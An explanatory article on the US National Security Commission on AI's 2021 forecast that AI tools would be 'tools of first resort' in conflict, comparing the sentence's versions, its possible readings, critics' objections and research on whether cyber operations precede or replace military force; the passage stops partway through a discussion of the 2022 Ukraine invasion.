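# The US AI commission's 2021 forecast that AI would supply "the tools of first resort" in conflict

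## What the commission said, and how the sentence has been quoted

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a US advisory body that worked from 2019 to 2021 on how the country should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) for its security and defense. In its *Final Report*, sent to Congress and the President on 1 March 2021, the Commission predicted that "AI-enhanced capabilities will be the tools of first resort" in the conflicts of a new era. Readers often simplify this to mean that hostile states will use disinformation and hacking before military force, or instead of it. The Commission's wording is broader and covers lethal drones as well as fake videos. The Commission also worded the forecast in several ways, which differ on who will use the tools and on how sure it was.

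### The Commission and its report

Congress created the Commission in 2018 through Section 1051 of the annual defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. According to NSCAI's *Preface* to the report, Congress asked for recommendations on advancing AI, machine learning and related technologies to meet the country's security and defense needs. It told the Commission to consider competitiveness, technological advantage, international cooperation, research funding, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics, data and the future evolution of AI, but did not request a forecast of how conflicts would begin.

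The Commission had 15 members. Congress appointed 12, the secretary of defense two and the secretary of commerce one, as the security news site HSToday reported. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Four members were executives at large technology companies: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology companies for the US intelligence agencies, and Gilman Louie was a venture capitalist. Steve Chien, Kenneth Ford, William Mark and Jason Matheny came from research institutes, and José-Marie Griffiths was a university president. Mignon Clyburn had been a federal communications regulator and Katharina McFarland a Pentagon acquisition official.

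The members began work in the spring of 2019. They issued interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020 and posted more than 700 pages of draft material for public comment, so outsiders can compare earlier and later wording. On 1 March 2021 they unanimously approved the final report in an online public session, according to the Commission's press release, which the trade site Datanami reposted as *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The vote covered the whole document, which was 756 pages long according to The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021). All 15 members therefore endorsed the forecast, though nothing suggests that they voted on that sentence separately. On 12 March, Schmidt, Work and colleagues presented the recommendations to two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony* (2021). The Commission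 dissolved on 1 October 2021.

### The versions of the sentence

The sentence exists in at least four versions. The earliest is in the introduction to NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), dated January. Two more are in the report published in March. One opens Part I of the executive summary, and the other is in Schmidt and Work's signed *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* at the front. Work spoke the fourth at the public session on 1 March, and the news site The Debrief printed it in *U.S. Unprepared For Coming AI Threat, National Security Commission Finds*.

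| Version | Wording | Who would use the tools | Examples given alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, January 2021 (NSCAI) | "AI-enabled capabilities will be tools of first resort" | State and non-state actors who want to challenge the US but avoid direct military confrontation | Information operations, cyber attacks, data harvesting |
| Executive summary, March 2021 (NSCAI) | "AI-enhanced capabilities will be the tools of first resort" | Strategic competitors, rogue states, terrorists, criminals | A range from deepfakes to lethal drones |
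| Letter, March 2021 (Schmidt and Work) | "We fear AI tools will be weapons of first resort" | State adversaries, criminals, terrorists | Disinformation, cyber attacks, commercial drones with AI software |
| Work's remarks, 1 March 2021 (The Debrief) | "AI tools will be weapons of first resort" | "particularly between great powers" | Cyber attacks, disinformation |

The largest change is between the first two rows. In the draft, the sentence opens a paragraph about adversaries who intend to stay out of a war with the United States. These adversaries gather data, use AI to find weak points in individuals, society and critical infrastructure, work out how best to manipulate behavior, "and then act". The paragraph doesn't mention drones or soldiers. The Commission discusses drones one paragraph earlier, in a passage on how AI spreads to new users, citing Azerbaijan's use of Turkish drones and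 Israeli loitering munitions (weapons that circle over an area until they find a target) against Armenia in 2020. It discusses military uses later, under a statement that "competitors are actively developing AI concepts and technologies for military use".

In one sentence of the executive summary, the Commission wrote that AI-enhanced capabilities will be the tools of first resort as rival powers "develop AI concepts and technologies for military and other malign uses" and as cheap applications, from deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to lethal drones, reach rogue states, terrorists and criminals. The wording is so close to the three draft passages that the sentence looks like a condensed version of them. The January table of contents lists no executive summary, so someone probably wrote one later by condensing the introduction. If so, the sentence's wider scope may come more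 from editing than from a change of mind about how conflicts start.

The narrower idea survived into March. *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, NSCAI's web summary of the report's first chapter, describes adversaries who challenge the United States "below the threshold of direct military confrontation" through cyber attacks, espionage, psychological and political warfare, and financial instruments. It does not use the phrase "first resort". Either the draft or this chapter is a fair source for attributing the narrower view to the Commission, but the executive summary's sentence is broader.

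The published wording, "*the* tools of first resort", is stronger than "tools of first resort" because it leaves no room for other tools that an actor might also try first. The switch from "enabled" to "enhanced" probably means little, because the Commission used "AI-enabled" for the same cyber and disinformation attacks three sentences later. "Weapons", the word used in the letter and in Work's remarks, sounds more military than "tools", but Schmidt and Work applied it to disinformation as well as drones.

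The versions also differ in confidence. Schmidt and Work wrote that they *fear* an outcome, and a person can fear something without thinking it likely. The executive summary uses "will be". Work left out the word "fear" when he spoke on the day of the vote. After adding that AI would accelerate cyber attacks and disinformation, he told the meeting, "We don't believe there's any debate over this point." It is unclear whether "this point" included the remark about first resort or only the one about acceleration.

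Work shifted the emphasis to the strongest states by adding "particularly between great powers". In the printed report, half of the executive summary's sentence is about rogue states, terrorists and criminals, whom cheap AI would help most. "Between" also implies that the United States could use these weapons as well as be targeted by them, whereas in the other three versions the users are America's adversaries.

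None of the four versions has a date, a probability or a measure. "A new era of conflict" and "future conflicts" have no start or end, and the Commission gave no threshold for judging the forecast right or wrong. Elsewhere in the same summary, it gave dates and figures. It wanted the military to be AI-ready by 2025 and federal spending on non-defense AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and it warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The sentence about first resort is closer to a framing for those recommendations than to a prediction the Commission expected anyone to score.

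### What "first resort" can mean

"First resort" reverses the more familiar "last resort". In the just-war tradition of Western thought about when war is permissible, a state may go to war only as a last resort, after it has tried or ruled out peaceful means. A first resort is whatever an actor tries before anything else, and the phrase doesn't specify what comes second, or whether anything does. In everyday use, it can also mean "the usual choice", with little sense of sequence. For example, a doctor's treatment of first resort is the one most patients get, and for many of them it is the only one.

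Three different claims fit the words.

On the "before force" reading, states and groups use AI-enabled tools earlier in a conflict than they use weapons. The word "first" and the echo of "last resort" support this reading. The order can be seen only if some of these conflicts go on to kinetic force, meaning physical attack with weapons. Researchers can check the reading by dating events, but they must also establish that AI played a part in the early ones and decide when a conflict begins. Cyber operations come first almost by definition if a conflict begins with the first hostile intrusion into a computer network, but if it begins with the first shot, they come first only when someone uses them in the run-up.

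On the "instead of force" reading, states use AI-enabled tools where they would otherwise have used weapons. The January draft supports this reading best, because it describes actors who want to avoid direct military confrontation. But the support is limited, because when a government that was never going to attack the United States hacks an American agency, it commits an additional hostile act rather than replacing an attack. To confirm substitution, a researcher has to judge what the government would have done without the tools, which is much harder than working out the order of events.

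On the "AI in everything" reading, whatever an actor uses first, weapons included, will depend on AI. This reading fits the executive summary best, because the summary counts lethal drones among the tools of first resort. A lethal drone strike is kinetic force, so it can hardly precede or replace kinetic force, and the sentence has to allow for conflicts that open with violence. The letter also supports this reading, since it describes commercial drones that AI software turns into "smart weapons". But read this way, the forecast may tell us very little. The Commission wrote in the draft that it expected AI to be "incorporated into virtually all future technology". If that is right, any tool that opens a future conflict will contain some AI, and the forecast will come true whatever states decide to do. To give the forecast content, one has to ask how much the AI contributes and whether the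 same attack would have worked without it.

The claim that AI-enabled disinformation and cyber attacks will precede or replace kinetic force is therefore an interpretation of the report. None of the four versions ranks AI tools against kinetic force or predicts less of it. The interpretation is a reasonable inference from the draft, in which the actors' motive is to avoid a military confrontation. But it is wrong as an account of the published executive summary, because it leaves out the military uses and the drones that the Commission included in the same sentence.

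### Who has quoted it

The clearest press quotation is in The Debrief, which quoted Work's spoken version and correctly attributed it to him at the public meeting, not to the text of the report. The article opens with a sentence about "cyber-competition with China", and the quotation continues directly into the remark about cyber attacks and disinformation. Drones are not mentioned. A reader who first saw the forecast there would naturally conclude that the "weapons of first resort" were hacking and propaganda. That conclusion is closer to the "before force" and "instead of force" readings, although neither Work nor the site made a claim about order or substitution.

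Other accounts passed over the sentence. HSToday quoted the executive summary at length, including three sentences from the paragraph that the forecast opens, but left out the forecast. The Commission's press release, as Datanami reposted it, is about leadership, talent, hardware and innovation, and doesn't mention first resort. China was the main story elsewhere. *AI panel urges US to boost tech skills amid China's rise* (O'Brien, 2021), in the Associated Press, opened with the call to build up American AI skills and pursue AI-enabled weapons, and The War Zone opened with the prospect of China replacing the United States as the world leader in AI. Neither the Commission's publicists nor these journalists seem to have regarded the sentence as one of the report's main findings.

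The versions are easy to misquote because their wording is nearly identical. "Weapons of first resort" comes from the letter and Work's remarks, and "AI-enhanced" comes from the executive summary. A writer who quotes the Commission as predicting that "AI tools will be weapons of first resort" has left out the letter's "We fear", the only hedge in any of the versions.

No well-known study appears to test the sentence explicitly. Scholars have examined the underlying questions, such as whether cyber operations come before invasions and whether states use them as a substitute for force, but much of that research concerns hacking and propaganda in general. The Commission itself acknowledged, in its chapter on emerging threats, that adversaries "do not need AI" to carry out widespread cyber attacks or to interfere in elections. Evidence that cyber attacks preceded an invasion would therefore bear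 on the forecast only if AI had a real part in them.

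## The commission's argument and its critics

The Commission gave its reasons for the forecast in the January draft, the executive summary, the letter from Schmidt and Work, and the chapters on emerging threats, warfare and autonomous weapons. In their strongest form, these reasons make up a seven-step argument.

1. Open societies depend on digital systems, which attackers can break into. Phones, cars, household devices and social media also collect data that an attacker can use.
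2. Rival states already attack the United States in ways that fall short of war, through hacking, espionage, propaganda and financial pressure.
3. AI makes these attacks cheaper, more precise and larger.
4. The tools spread quickly, because much of the software is free and the hardware is on general sale. Weak states, criminals and terrorists will have them too.
5. Attacks will come too fast, and in too great a number, for human defenders to handle alone.
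6. Hostile actors will therefore reach for AI-enabled tools first.
7. The United States must therefore adopt AI to defend itself.

The Commission gave the least support to the sixth step, the forecast itself. It said the forecast would come true if rivals developed the tools and cheap versions spread, but it didn't explain why anyone who had the tools would use them before anything else.

### How AI would help an attacker

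In its chapter on emerging threats, NSCAI divided AI's contribution to propaganda into message, audience and medium. For the message, software can write original text and produce fake images, audio and video that people struggle to tell from real ones. To find the right audience, it can build profiles of what individuals like, believe and do. The medium is the platform, whose ranking algorithms decide what users see and can spread false material further. Twentieth-century propagandists sent one powerful message to a million people, and a campaign with AI can also send "a million individualized messages", each based on the target's online life, emotional state and social circle. AI mainly saves labor, since human writers could tailor messages to a few hundred important people but not to a whole electorate.

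Tailoring on this scale requires personal data. The Commission feared that foreign governments would combine commercially available data with data they had stolen, as in the 2015 breach of the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency. They could then track, manipulate or coerce individuals. Advertisers already used AI to decide whom to target, and the Commission expected hostile governments to copy their methods.

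The Commission's main example of an AI-enabled cyber attack was malware that changes form after it enters a computer. Traditional antivirus software looks for files that match known samples, so it can miss a program that rewrites itself into thousands of variants. The Commission also saw uses for machine learning in every phase of a hacking campaign.

NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, the third chapter of the report, makes the military part of the argument. To hit a target, a military usually passes data from a sensor, such as a camera on an aircraft, through several people to whoever can shoot. AI would automate some of the steps in between. It would also allow something closer to a web, in which many sensors and weapons share information. The Commission expected this to speed up attacks, identify targets more accurately and reduce harm to bystanders.

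### The evidence in 2021

The Commission could cite few actual attacks, and most of its evidence concerned what was feasible. In its executive summary, it called the "limited uses of AI-enabled attacks to date" the tip of the iceberg.

The commission's most striking figure was that mutating malware made up more than 90% of malicious executable files. The figure came from a 2018 report by Webroot, a company that sells security software. It doesn't show how common AI is, because virus writers were already using mutation without machine learning in the early 1990s. The commission also claimed that AI tools could already find vulnerabilities, conceal malware and attack selectively. It cited a review of research on automated software testing, a security-testing tool on the code-sharing site GitHub, and DeepLocker, a demonstration by IBM researchers. These are reasonable evidence that attackers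 could build such tools, but none is an example of a state using one.

On disinformation, the Commission said that rival states were "already using AI-powered malign information", but its web summary of the chapter gives no example or source. The evidence of intent is better. RAND's *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (2023) describes how Li, a researcher at the Chinese military's top institute for information warfare, set out a vision of manipulating social media with AI in a leading Chinese military journal.

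The draft's main wartime example was Azerbaijan's 2020 drone campaign against Armenia, which, NSCAI wrote, "confirmed that autonomous military capabilities are spreading". The claim about spread is well supported. Azerbaijan is not a great power, yet its arsenal included Turkish TB2 drones, acquired only that year, and several types of Israeli loitering munition, according to CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* (2020). CSET's *The military is calling in AI for support* attributes Azerbaijan's dominance partly to cheap armed drones that destroyed Armenian tanks.

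The word "autonomous" is too strong, however. According to Defence Blog's *Azerbaijan's loitering munition spotted during military exercises*, one of the Israeli munitions, the Harop, either homes in on radio emissions by itself or attacks a target that an operator has selected. Anti-radar missiles have homed in on emissions since the 1960s. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a later analysis, concluded that nobody had yet fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish. The example also fits only the "AI in everything" reading of the forecast, because Azerbaijan used the drones to fight a conventional war, not to avoid one.

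The Commission's other examples of autonomous weapons were weaker. The report's fourth chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, cited Russian robotic ground vehicles in Syria that, by the Commission's own account, performed poorly. It also cited a Chinese armed drone, the Blowfish A3, but relied on the manufacturer's advertising for evidence that the drone was autonomous.

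### Whether "cheaper and better" means "first"

The Commission concedes that adversaries can hack and interfere in elections without AI. This strengthens the second step of its argument but weakens the link between AI and the order in which states use their tools. If a government already tries hacking and propaganda before force, AI didn't cause that choice. The forecast is then only that governments will add AI to the tools they already use first, which is plausible but much less dramatic.

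The Commission's inference that AI tools would be used first because they are "cheaper and better" also relies on assumptions it didn't state. A lower price is a reason to use a tool more often, but whether an actor uses it first depends on what the actor wants, whether the tool can achieve it and what response it would provoke. For example, a government can leak stolen emails to embarrass a rival, but not to occupy territory.

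Price also matters only relative to the alternatives, which the Commission expected AI to improve too. If AI makes drones cheaper and targeting faster, a government might turn to force sooner. That is compatible with the "AI in everything" reading but counts against the "instead of force" reading. The Commission's argument works best for actors with few alternatives, such as a criminal group or a weak state that could never threaten the United States with an army but can hack a hospital or buy a drone.

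AI may also help more with some of these tools than with others. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds under institutional conditions that war may not offer, and that the uncertainty of conflict tends to frustrate ambitious military automation. Online propaganda uses commercial platforms, where data is plentiful and mistakes matter little, so if Lindsay is right, AI should help a propagandist more than a general. That would favor the narrower forecast in the January draft over the broader one published in March. But sending more messages doesn't necessarily change more minds, and an expert quoted in Defense One (2025) thought it still unclear whether AI increases the impact of influence operations.

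The claim that humans can't keep pace is strongest for missiles and drone swarms, where defenders may have only seconds to react. Propaganda campaigns can run for months, and defenders struggle more with their volume than their speed.

Few of the Commission's recommendations depend on the forecast. The Commission asked for a 24-hour center to counter foreign disinformation, research on detecting fakes, better protection of personal data, and AI-enabled cyber defenses. These make sense if adversaries use AI at any stage of a conflict. The proposals on chips, immigration and research funding rest mainly on competition with China. Some of the cyber advice doesn't depend on AI. The Commission warned that AI "can't defend inherently vulnerable digital infrastructure" and urged Congress to keep carrying out the proposals of the earlier Cyberspace Solarium Commission. The forecast adds urgency,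 because if hostile AI tools will appear at the start of a conflict, the United States needs to build its defenses before a crisis.

### Supporters

Much of the early response was favorable. Megan Lamberth and Martijn Rasser, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, praised the report in Defense One's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence*. They accepted that the US lead over China was shrinking and that the government had to act quickly. A columnist for The Cipher Brief, a national security site, quoted the draft's predictions about future battlefields and then called them "facts". Arizona State University's news service said in *Artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2021) that the Commission's view of AI's power was "not hyperbole" but the assessment of leading technologists and security professionals.

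Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, gave more specific support for the commission's point about AI tools spreading. At a CNAS panel the week the report came out (CNAS 2021), she named the proliferation of AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction as one of two main risks of military competition in AI, with autonomous drones as the obvious example.

Most of this support was for the claim that AI is powerful and the United States is unprepared. That claim could be true even if AI tools are not the first ones used in a conflict.

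### Suchman's unexamined premises

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, argued that the report rests on six "unexamined premises." She wrote about them for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and went through them in an interview, *AI and National Security* (Hendrix, 2021). The premises are that security comes from military and technological dominance, that the Commission was independent, that AI is a coherent technology, that the United States is in an arms race with China, that AI's weaknesses call for more investment in it, and that autonomous weapons are inevitable.

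Suchman doubted that the United States was militarily vulnerable. It spent as much on defense as the next ten countries combined and had roughly 800 bases around the world, and she argued that pursuing dominance might create the hostility that Washington wanted to counter. The Commission argued that AI threatened America's technological lead and that rivals were already attacking in ways that avoid direct military confrontation. This is a good answer to her doubt about vulnerability, since military bases don't prevent hacking, but it doesn't show that further military dominance would prevent it.

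Suchman also called "AI" largely a marketing term for data analysis, which matters for the forecast because a prediction about "AI-enhanced" tools is easier to fulfill if ordinary data analysis counts as AI. Netflix and Amazon can recommend films and products well because they have a constant supply of data and a bad suggestion harms nobody. Software can learn to sort cats from dogs because those categories are stable, but "combatant" and "civilian" are not, and a mistake can kill someone. NSCAI had acknowledged that some AI systems were "narrow and brittle" and that all of them needed rigorous testing, and its chapter on autonomous weapons left the weighing of civilian harm to human commanders. AI systems in 2026 do far more than Suchman described, but better software doesn't settle who counts as a combatant. *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, in Issues in Science and Technology,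 raises the same doubt, using Ukraine and Gaza as its cases.

Critics also complained that the Commission treated every weakness of AI as a reason to spend more on it. The Commission did ask for more research on AI security, but it also wrote that if systems routinely fail, leaders will not adopt them and Congress will not fund them. It accepted that failure could justify rejecting a particular system, but not doubting the whole program.

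### Arms racing and escalation

Suchman argued that talk of arms races helps cause them by making spending seem necessary. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* compared the Commission's warnings about China with the Cold War claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and missiles. The article predicted that the recommendations would draw universities into military work, lead to discrimination against Chinese scholars, and take money from medical research and climate policy. It also urged Congress to ask whether AI would decide future battles.

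In reply, the Commission could point to the Chinese plans it cited, which included a national program, begun in 2017, to lead the world in AI by 2030, and investment in drone swarms to contest US naval supremacy. These plans predate the Commission, so its report can't have started the competition. American spending could still speed it up, and the Commission didn't rebut that point. It did recommend talks with China and opposed cutting all scientific ties, as The Nation acknowledged.

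The Commission warned that AI would shorten decisions from minutes to seconds and concluded that defenders needed AI as well. Suchman called this a self-fulfilling prophecy because automation speeds up fighting, and that speed is then used to justify more automation. She preferred that governments agree to slow down, and noted that about 30 countries supported a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves.

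In *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the arms control writer Michael Klare (2021) reported on a November 2020 meeting at which arms control experts put their concerns to the Commission's representatives. The experts said that if commanders on both sides relied on AI to make decisions in battle, events could move too fast for humans to understand and lead to the early, unintended use of nuclear weapons. They wanted humans to keep control of all nuclear decisions, automated "tripwires" to block any escalation that humans had not approved, and talks with Russia and China. Klare criticized the Cold War tone of the Commission's report but wrote that the Commission had adopted all of these proposals in some form.

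The Commission still rejected a ban. In its chapter on autonomous weapons, it argued that states had not agreed on a definition, that inspectors could verify compliance only by reading the code inside other countries' weapons, and that Russia and China would probably not honor their commitments. But it accepted much of the argument about escalation. It wrote that AI-enabled weapons might malfunction, interact in untested ways or misread signals, and that faster warfare would leave less time to calm a crisis. This weakens the "instead of force" reading, at least where the tools of first resort are weapons such as drones, because a government might choose them to keep a conflict small and end up in a larger one.

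### Commissioners whose companies sold AI

Suchman challenged the Commission's independence because its members' employers included big technology companies and universities with large amounts of Pentagon funding. She granted that the members had relevant expertise but argued that they also had an interest in more spending on AI. Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for research "a modest down payment" and envisioned hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years. ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats* pointed out that no privacy or civil rights group had a seat on the Commission.

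The Commission defended itself mainly by pointing to its procedures. In its preface, it stressed that it had held five public sessions totaling about 15 hours, released more than 2,500 pages of material while answering freedom of information requests, and consulted civil society groups, academics and government agencies. These measures let outsiders inspect the work, but they did not remove anyone's financial interest in the result.

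VentureBeat reported that two commissioners, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, abstained from chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. In the January draft, those chapters cover the foundations of future defense and the acceleration of AI innovation. VentureBeat mentioned no abstention by Safra Catz of Oracle or Andrew Jassy of Amazon Web Services, whose companies also sold cloud computing. The abstentions qualify the Commission's unanimous vote but don't affect the forecast, which is in the executive summary.

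A financial interest doesn't make an argument false, and readers can check the claims about malware or Azerbaijan's drones against other sources. The interest matters more for the claim that those who have AI tools will turn to them first, because the Commission supported it with little besides its members' own judgment.

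## Are cyber attacks and disinformation used before or instead of force?

Scholars were debating a version of the Commission's claim before the Commission made it. They asked how governments use cyber operations (breaking into, spying on or disrupting computer systems for political or military ends) when they could also use force. Little of this research concerns AI, but it bears directly on the "before force" and "instead of force" readings of "tools of first resort".

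### What hacking is for

Some scholars regard cyber operations as a substitute for force. A government that can damage an enemy's weapons program through its computers doesn't need to bomb it, and can deny responsibility, which lowers the risk of retaliation abroad and criticism at home. The standard example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. According to Kostyuk and Gartzke (2022), in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia’s Invasion*, the United States and Israel allegedly built it and used it in place of Israeli air strikes. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, described hacking as an "offramp" from a crisis, because leaders can answer a provocation with a cyber attack and stop there.

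Other scholars expect hacking to accompany force, with attackers shutting down radar or communications while aircraft and tanks move in. Unlike either group, Kostyuk and Gartzke think states mostly hack and fight separately, because the two achieve different things. Hacking is good for stealing secrets and influencing opinion, but taking territory or replacing a regime still requires soldiers. Hacking is also hard to coordinate with a battle, since hackers need time to find a weakness and may be able to use it only once.

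Kostyuk and Gartzke statistically analyzed the cyber and conventional campaigns that rival states conducted from 2000 to 2010. Rivals rarely used cyber operations to replace military ones or to support them. The analysis did find a looser connection, which they call "indirect substitution": countries with more internet access had more cyber conflicts and fewer conventional ones. They suggest that as wealth depends less on land and more on knowledge, governments gain less from invading and more from spying. Such a long-term change in what states compete for would not show that any particular government hacked a rival it would otherwise have attacked. The data are also old, ending about when the US military set up its Cyber Command.

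Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested these theories. In December 2021, Keir Giles of Chatham House, a British think tank, argued that a destructive cyber onslaught could pressure Kyiv into concessions. In January 2022, Jason Healey of Columbia University predicted that Russia would open any invasion with cyber attacks. The cyber attacks did come first, as Healey predicted, but Russia then used military force as well.

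### Cyber attacks and fighting, day by day

Cyber attacks and fighting should rise together if hackers work in support of troops, while fighting should fall after a burst of cyber attacks if hacking forces an enemy to back down. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) looked for both patterns in eastern Ukraine. They collected 1,841 cyber attacks from August 2013 to February 2016 and 26,289 violent events from February 2014 to February 2016, keeping only those that more than one source had reported. Most of the cyber attacks were minor, such as floods of traffic that knock a website offline.

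They counted each side's cyber attacks and acts of violence for every day and fitted a model called a vector autoregression:

Yₜ = B₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + BₚYₜ₋ₚ + GXₜ + μ₀ + μ₁t + eₜ

Yₜ contains the four counts for day t: violence and cyber attacks by each side. The B terms measure how much each count depends on all four counts over the previous p days. Xₜ marks elections, holidays and ceasefires, which might affect hacking and fighting at the same time. The μ terms allow for a constant level and a steady trend, and eₜ is the variation left over.

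Each side's violence helped predict the other's. After a burst of rebel attacks, government operations rose and peaked about two days later. At 30 days, changes in government operations accounted for 12 percent of the variation in rebel violence, and changes in rebel attacks for 7 percent of the variation in government operations. Cyber attacks never accounted for more than about 2 percent of the variation in either side's violence. The two groups of hackers didn't respond noticeably to each other, either. Kostyuk and Zhukov repeated the analysis using data on 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 acts of violence in Syria's civil war from 2011 to 2016, and got similar results.

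This is strong evidence that low-level hacking makes little difference in the middle of a war. It is weaker evidence about first resort, because the main analysis covers May 2014 to February 2015, when the two sides were already fighting. Kostyuk and Zhukov also excluded pure propaganda and spying campaigns that ran at a constant level. They couldn't analyze Russia's 2008 war with Georgia because it lasted only five days. That war fits the "before force" reading better. Kostyuk and Gartzke report that several Georgian government websites went down or displayed pro-Kremlin propaganda weeks before the invasion.

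### Why hacking is slow

A government can try hacking first only if it has an attack ready. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that this is a serious constraint, because hackers have to find a weakness, get in unnoticed and learn how the system works before they can do much damage. They therefore face a trade-off between speed, the intensity of the effects and control over them, and improving one tends to weaken the other two. Maschmeyer tested the idea on five operations in Ukraine that he attributes to Russian-sponsored hackers.

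| Target or malware | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | The commission restored its systems from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost electricity for up to six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Disruption ended within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Lasting destruction of data, with unintended damage elsewhere |
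| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Small disruption that the hackers kept under control |

Only NotPetya had a measurable effect on the balance of power, and its creators gave up control of the malware to achieve that effect. The most ambitious attacks on the power grid took the longest to prepare, but engineers reversed their effects within hours.

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, replied that this assessment ignored several key factors. Maschmeyer answered in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that cyber operations become less attractive as a government's goals become more important and urgent. If so, hacking is least useful in crises that might lead to war. But a government can avoid much of this problem by doing the slow work years ahead. A president who has to respond to an attack immediately can't wait for a 19-month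 operation but can use access that hackers already have.

### What players choose in wargames

Leaders rarely explain why they hacked a rival instead of bombing it, but researchers can give wargame players both options and record what they do. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* analyzes six games that the US Naval War College held from 2011 to 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of them, players launched cyber attacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put systems on nuclear alert than to hack, and some feared that a cyber attack could "lead to nuclear war". In the other game, a risk-taking team leader started with cyber attacks and followed them with a large conventional offensive.

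*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) reports a similar order in other simulated crises, with governments more likely to try military, economic or diplomatic measures before they turned to cyber operations. Authoritarian governments escalated to cyber measures 35 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for democracies.

These results are evidence against hacking as a first resort, but they may not apply to propaganda. *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2022) describes a crisis game run over two years with more than 500 players. Before war broke out, players used cyber operations mainly to shape narratives, alongside diplomacy, and after the conflict escalated they used them to support the military. The operations had little influence on how violent the crises became.

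The best evidence that cyber operations replace force is an experiment by Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024), in *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures*. Players managed a military dispute between two equally powerful rivals. The researchers randomly varied whether a cyber incident triggered the crisis and whether players could respond with cyber operations. Whatever the trigger, players with cyber options escalated less than those without, because they used them in place of conventional ones. Given the random assignment, differences in the players' temperament are unlikely to explain the result.

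This seems to contradict the Naval War College games, perhaps because the players were in different positions. Schneider suggests that Americans may hold back from hacking because they have overwhelming conventional superiority and many vulnerable computers. Players in the experiment had no such superiority. Officials may also have become less afraid of cyber operations since 2016, in which case the older games are a poor guide to current behavior.

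Fischerkeller (2021), in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, doubts that hacking is a safe way out of a crisis. He notes that there was then no experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between nuclear-armed peers. Malware could spread from a military network to a civilian one, and a government expecting war might not believe it was an accident. He also questions the appeal of reversible attacks, because being able to back out easily weakens the threat that might make the other side back down. These are good reasons for leaders to be careful, but they don't show that leaders would refuse to use hacking, and the players in the experiment did use it.

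### How recent conflicts opened

The table below dates each crisis from a prominent opening act and ignores the hacking that goes on between many rivals all the time.

| Conflict | First hostile act | What followed | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Iran, June 2019 | Attacks on two oil tankers, allegedly by Iran; Iran then shot down a US drone | US cyber strike on Iranian military computers, but no air strikes | The day Iran shot down the drone |
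| Russia and Ukraine, 2022 | Defacement of 70 Ukrainian websites in January | Viasat hack, then invasion on 24 February | More than a month; the Viasat hack came an hour before the invasion |
| Hamas and Israel, October 2023 | Hamas's armed assault | Hamas's first cyber attacks | 12 minutes |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April | Indian strikes on Pakistan on 7 May | 15 days |
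| Israel and Iran, June 2025 | Israeli air strikes on 13 June | Major Israeli cyber attacks | Nearly a week |
| US, Israel and Iran, 2026 | US cyber and space operations | Air and missile strikes on 28 February | Not disclosed |

Cyber operations came first in two of the six cases, and force followed in both.

The 2019 crisis between the US and Iran is the clearest example of a cyber attack replacing force. *U.S. struck Iranian military computers after downing of drone* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reported that American hackers disabled computers that controlled Iranian rocket and missile launchers as President Trump backed away from a conventional strike. But *With Trump's Approval, Pentagon Launched Cyber Strikes Against Iran* (Nakashima, 2019) reported that the operation had been planned for weeks, if not months. The Pentagon proposed it after the tanker attacks, so it probably wasn't devised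 as an alternative to the air strikes, and Trump might have approved both. It also wasn't the first resort, since Iran had already shot down the drone.

Ukraine in 2022 is a better example of hacking before force. After the January defacements, Microsoft found malware on Ukrainian government computers that corrupted files while posing as ransomware. In February, hackers disrupted the country's largest commercial bank and the defense ministry's websites. Kostyuk and Gartzke judged the damage modest, and the bank restored its services within hours. The most serious attack hit Viasat, an American satellite company that the Ukrainian military relied on. US, EU and UK officials blamed Russian government hackers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022). Viasat's *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview* dates the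 start of the malicious traffic to about 03:02 UTC, just after 5 a.m. in Kyiv.

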